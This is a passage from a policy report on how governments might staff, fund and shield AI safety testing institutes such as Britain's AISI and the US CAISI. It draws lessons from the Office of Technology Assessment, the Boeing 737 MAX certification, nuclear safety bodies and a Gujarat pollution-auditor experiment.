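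Public supercomputers can provide part of the computing power. AISI has priority access to a British computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. Public machines can train test models and run open-weight ones, but they can't run a closed model unless the developer hands over its weights.

Developers may also offer free use of their models. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in credits. Credits may suit a biosecurity lab, but a team that judges developers' claims should pay for its own use, because a company could withdraw its credits after an unwelcome finding.

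### Hiring people who know the technology

IFP's salary figure of $195,200 was the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. IFP thinks senior researchers would need more, which special hiring rules allow. In Britain, DSIT advertised for an AISI research engineer at £85,000, plus a pension contribution of £24,624, and the post of AISI director was advertised at £100,000–162,500. Leading developers can pay experienced researchers several times as much, often partly in shares. Public bodies can attract some very good people by offering early access to many companies' models and a say in policy. They should expect many of these people to leave after a few years, so it helps if at least two people understand each part of the work.

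Nationality rules further limit who can be hired. CAISI requires US citizenship and generally expects staff to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. AISI opened its director's post to Irish and Commonwealth citizens and some EU citizens. CAISI's citizenship rule makes it easier to give staff classified work, but it excludes many of the foreign researchers who work in American laboratories.

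The best candidates often come from the companies they would judge. AISI's chief technology officer led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, led alignment research at OpenAI. People with this background know the technology well, but they may own shares in their old company, have friends there or hope to return.

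Officials can require new staff to sell their shares in AI companies. They can also bar staff from assessing a recent employer's claims, perhaps for two years, although this is difficult in a small team. If five of a team's twenty staff had recently come from the same company, a quarter of the team would be unable to work on that company's claims. Managers should therefore recruit from several companies, and from universities and security firms.

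### CAISSI in 2026

Good staff and enough computing power won't help if nobody sees the results. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as CAISI's director four days after he started. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. In May, the Commerce Department deleted without explanation part of a web page about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments.

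CAISSI also appears to have tested Anthropic's technology only days before the government's June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Transformer found little sign that the test results influenced the directive. A group of senior officials and presidential advisers made the decision among themselves.

Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, resigned in July after about three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the timing as delicate for federal technology policy. The centre has had no permanent director since, and the head of NIST does the job in addition to his own.

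In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. According to ABC News, which carried the story, critics fear the government could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry.

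Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that the move was made because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. These arguments deserve some weight, because CAISSI had little influence over the Fable decision while it reported only to the department.

The evidence about the new reporting arrangement is also weaker than the evidence about the directors, because it comes from anonymous sources. None of these accounts describes anyone altering a finding. But CAISSI no longer publishes its assessments, so outsiders could not tell if someone did.

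The ban on publishing has critics in the president's own party. In June, Republican Senator Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISSI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted that some of the work affects national security, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISSI's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret, but they don't apply to the results a feasibility decision needs, such as a finding that a safeguard blocked 95% of attacks at an overhead of 3%.

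### A British comparison

Britain has also moved its institute closer to the prime minister. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, responsibility for AISI was to pass from DSIT to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet in July 2026. AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

AISI's findings have nevertheless stayed public. On 30 November, the prime minister's office published a letter in which the AI Security Institute (2026) assessed current safety techniques. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that these techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence" that they will be adequate for much more capable systems. So reporting to a head of government doesn't by itself stop an institute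 from publishing.

The letter was an easy test of independence, though, because the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted an international agreement on AI and quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee in support of one. It would be a harder test if AISI found that a safeguard the government had promised was infeasible, or that one it had rejected for industry's sake was feasible. AISI also depends on developers' consent for access to their models, so it might be reluctant to upset developers as well as ministers.

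### How the Office of Technology Assessment closed

The Office of Technology Assessment, which checked OSHA's old cost estimates against the results, worked for Congress from the early 1970s. Its board had six Democrats and six Republicans. The office had about 140 permanent staff and an annual budget of about $22 million. Its reports were well regarded, but they often took more than a year, and some members of Congress complained that they arrived too late to use.

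In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment to cut Congress's own spending, and the office closed that September. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created it, so it still legally exists, but has no staff or money.

Transformer argues that writing CAISSI into law would shield it from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. That is probably right about an administration, but a statute offers little protection from a Congress that sets the budget each year. Neither a statute nor a balanced board saved the technology office. It might have had more defenders if its work had fed directly into decisions that legislators or agencies were obliged to make. If a rule could not take effect until such a body delivered an estimate, the body's closure would at least be noticed.

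### What the aviation regulator left to Boeing

For decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' employees do some of its aircraft certification work, because they know the designs and the agency could never hire specialists in every component. Flying became much safer over that period, so delegation isn't inherently unsafe.

The FAA left much of the detailed assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and this failed badly. Around 45 FAA employees oversaw roughly 1,500 people at the company who did certification work. The plane had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down based on a reading from one sensor. Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development, and some of the FAA staff who needed to know did not find out. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

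A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, a delay the company considered potentially catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who did certification work and answered the question said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

An AI regulator will also have to leave tests on the largest models to developers. Even if it writes and observes those tests, it needs enough of its own experts to recognise which parts it should not delegate. The FAA did not fully understand MCAS when it decided how much to leave to Boeing. An official who has never built a classifier could easily make the same mistake about a change to a classifier's threshold, which looks minor but can double the number of successful attacks.

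### Expert bodies for nuclear safety

Some countries separate the people who assess a reactor's safety from those who decide whether it may run. In France, from 2002 to 2024, a public institute called IRSN did the technical work and an authority called ASN made the decisions. IRSN had about 1,700 staff, more than three times as many as ASN. It published its written opinions to ASN, so anyone could see where ASN had departed from IRSN's advice.

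In 2023 the French government proposed merging the two, mainly to speed up decisions as the country prepared to build new reactors. Staff went on strike, and the National Assembly rejected the first attempt. Opponents feared that experts would soften their opinions to suit the colleagues who had to act on them. Parliament passed a new version in 2024, and the merged authority began work in January 2025. Its internal rules have to distinguish between staff who assess and staff who decide. It is too early to say whether the experts' opinions have changed.

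Germany's equivalent, GRS, is a non-profit company with several hundred staff. The federal government owns 46% of it, technical inspection associations own another 46%, and two states share the rest. This ownership makes GRS more independent of ministers than a government department is. But most of its income comes from contracts with federal ministries, so they choose many of the questions it studies, and the inspection associations earn money from industry.

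For AI, the French separation is worth copying even inside a single agency. One group would write and sign the estimate, and another would weigh it against the law and the possible losses. If the first group published its estimate on the same day as the decision, the public could compare the two without delaying the decision.

### Where to put the team

Each possible home has a different weakness.

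| Home | Expertise | Access | Pay | Conflicts of interest | Resistance to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Strong on law, often weak on building | Strongest, where the law compels developers | Usually civil service rates | May want its own rules to look achievable | Depends on how easily ministers can direct it |
| Separate public institute | Can gather specialists in one place | Voluntary, unless a regulator shares its powers | Some room to pay more | Needs developers' goodwill | Depends on its funding and its right to publish |
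| National laboratory | Strong on computing and weapons science | By contract, including to secrets | Often above civil service rates | May have developers as partners | Fairly good, as it has other work |
| Licensed private verifiers | Can grow quickly | By contract or as a condition of the licence | Market rates | Severe if developers choose and pay them | Strong against ministers, weak against clients |
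| Industry body | Best | Best, if members cooperate | Industry rates | Members gain from low standards | Weak against its largest members |

A regulator has the best access but also a reason to defend its own proposals, as when EPA assumed in 1972 that cars' emissions would improve with age. National laboratories have no rule to defend but may lack experience with commercial models. According to Transformer, some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories. But the department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so a move wouldn't remove every conflict of interest.

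#### Private verifiers

The draft Great American AI Act would move CAISSI out of NIST and have it license private organisations to audit models. Leading developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice. The companies that signed the White House accord have already agreed to hire outside auditors without any such licensing.

The main difficulty is that developers would be the auditors' customers. Garcia and Siegel Singh, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), propose that a federal clearinghouse accredit the auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign auditors to developers. They write that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by the companies or by auditors the companies choose. That is an exaggeration, because AISI and CAISI also test models, but it is a fair description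 of the private market.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this kind of arrangement. Factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the system for a random half of several hundred plants. Under the new system, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of their measurements repeated by other engineers. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants polluted less.

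The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from random assignment alone. Measuring smoke is easier than judging a safeguard, so the repeat measurements would be harder to copy for AI safeguards. Still, the result is good evidence that who chooses and pays the auditor affects what the auditor reports. It also suggests a problem with the opt-in fee, since the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to opt in.

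Verifiers are better suited to checking compliance than to judging feasibility. A verifier can test whether a developer's classifier meets a threshold set by officials. If it also advised on the threshold, it would have a reason to recommend one that keeps its clients happy or creates more auditing work.

#### Self-regulation

Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the president's AI coordinator, may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American nuclear operators created a similar organisation, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Its inspectors include experienced staff from other plants, who know where to look for problems. A bad rating from the institute costs an operator money because the operators' insurer takes the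 ratings into account.

The institute is effective partly because a regulator can shut plants down. It criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough change. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been asleep on duty, and the company then replaced its leaders. The institute's detailed reports are confidential, which encourages operators to be candid but would be a serious drawback for a body that had to justify a public rule.

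Nuclear operators also had an unusually strong reason to police each other, because one more accident could have closed them all. AI developers may come to feel the same way. However, they share an interest in low estimates of what is feasible, as American car makers allegedly did over pollution controls. An industry body could usefully pool records of failed attempts and data on attacks, but it shouldn't make the final judgement about what its members can do.

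#### A workable combination

The most promising arrangement is probably a separate public institute that writes the estimates, with support from other bodies. A regulator would use its legal powers to obtain documents for the institute, and a national laboratory would handle classified tests and large training runs. Licensed verifiers could check compliance once a rule exists. Britain already has such an institute, but it lacks the legal powers to obtain documents. The EU has those powers and could commission the rest of the work.

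The institute would need protection from both ministers and developers. A director with a fixed term of about five years would outlast most ministers. This may be hard to guarantee in the United States, because Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that two Supreme Court decisions have eroded agencies' independence. *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. *Loper Bright* ended judges' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. *Loper Bright* matters less here, since it gives judges the final say on what "feasible" means but doesn't require them to redo an agency's measurements.

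Even if the law can't protect the director, Congress could require the institute to publish each estimate within, say, 30 days of finishing it, along with a list of anything left out for security reasons. A minister could then overrule the institute but couldn't easily hide its disagreement.

A compulsory levy could fund the team instead of gifts or opt-in fees. If the six companies that signed the accord split the $12.3 million equally, each would pay about $2 million a year, and none could withhold its share after an unwelcome estimate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but Congress still decides how much it may spend. A levy therefore would not have stopped Congress from defunding the Office of Technology Assessment.
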